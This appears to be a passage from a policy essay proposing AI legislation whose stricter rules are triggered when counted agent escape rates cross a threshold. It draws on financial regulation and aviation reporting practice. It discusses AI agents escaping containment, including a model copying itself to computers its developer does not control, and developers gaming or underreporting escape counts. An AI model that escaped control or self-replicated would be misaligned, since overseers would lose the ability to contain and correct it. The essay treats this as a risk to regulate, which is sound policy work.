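The trigger makes reform less dependent on public attention, which drifted away from asbestos for decades at a time. It also lets legislators debate the strict clause calmly, before any emergency. Romano found this kind of debate missing when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. Bank regulators have used a similar device since the financial crisis. They score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

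The expiry date is meant to keep crisis rules from outlasting the reasons for them. Its known weaknesses are that lobbyists can block a renewal, as Coffee fears, and that legislators can renew by habit, as they did with the Patriot Act's section on business records. The reports would help because both sides would have six more quarters of figures, but they would not settle every dispute. If escapes fell to 2 per million, developers would say the clause was no longer needed, and its defenders would say it was working.

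Companies would try to game such a law. A developer could lower its escape rate by running millions of trivial tests, so the regulator should count only tests in which an agent has the tools to get out. A developer could also stop looking for escapes, since each one it reported would bring it closer to triggering the stricter clause. International aviation rules reduce this problem by having investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and an AI law could likewise avoid punishing developers who report promptly.

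A trigger also works only if there are incidents to count before the disaster. If a new model's first serious failure were the catastrophe, the quarterly figures would give no warning. For a short list of dangers, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer does not control, the duty to contain the model would have to apply from the start.
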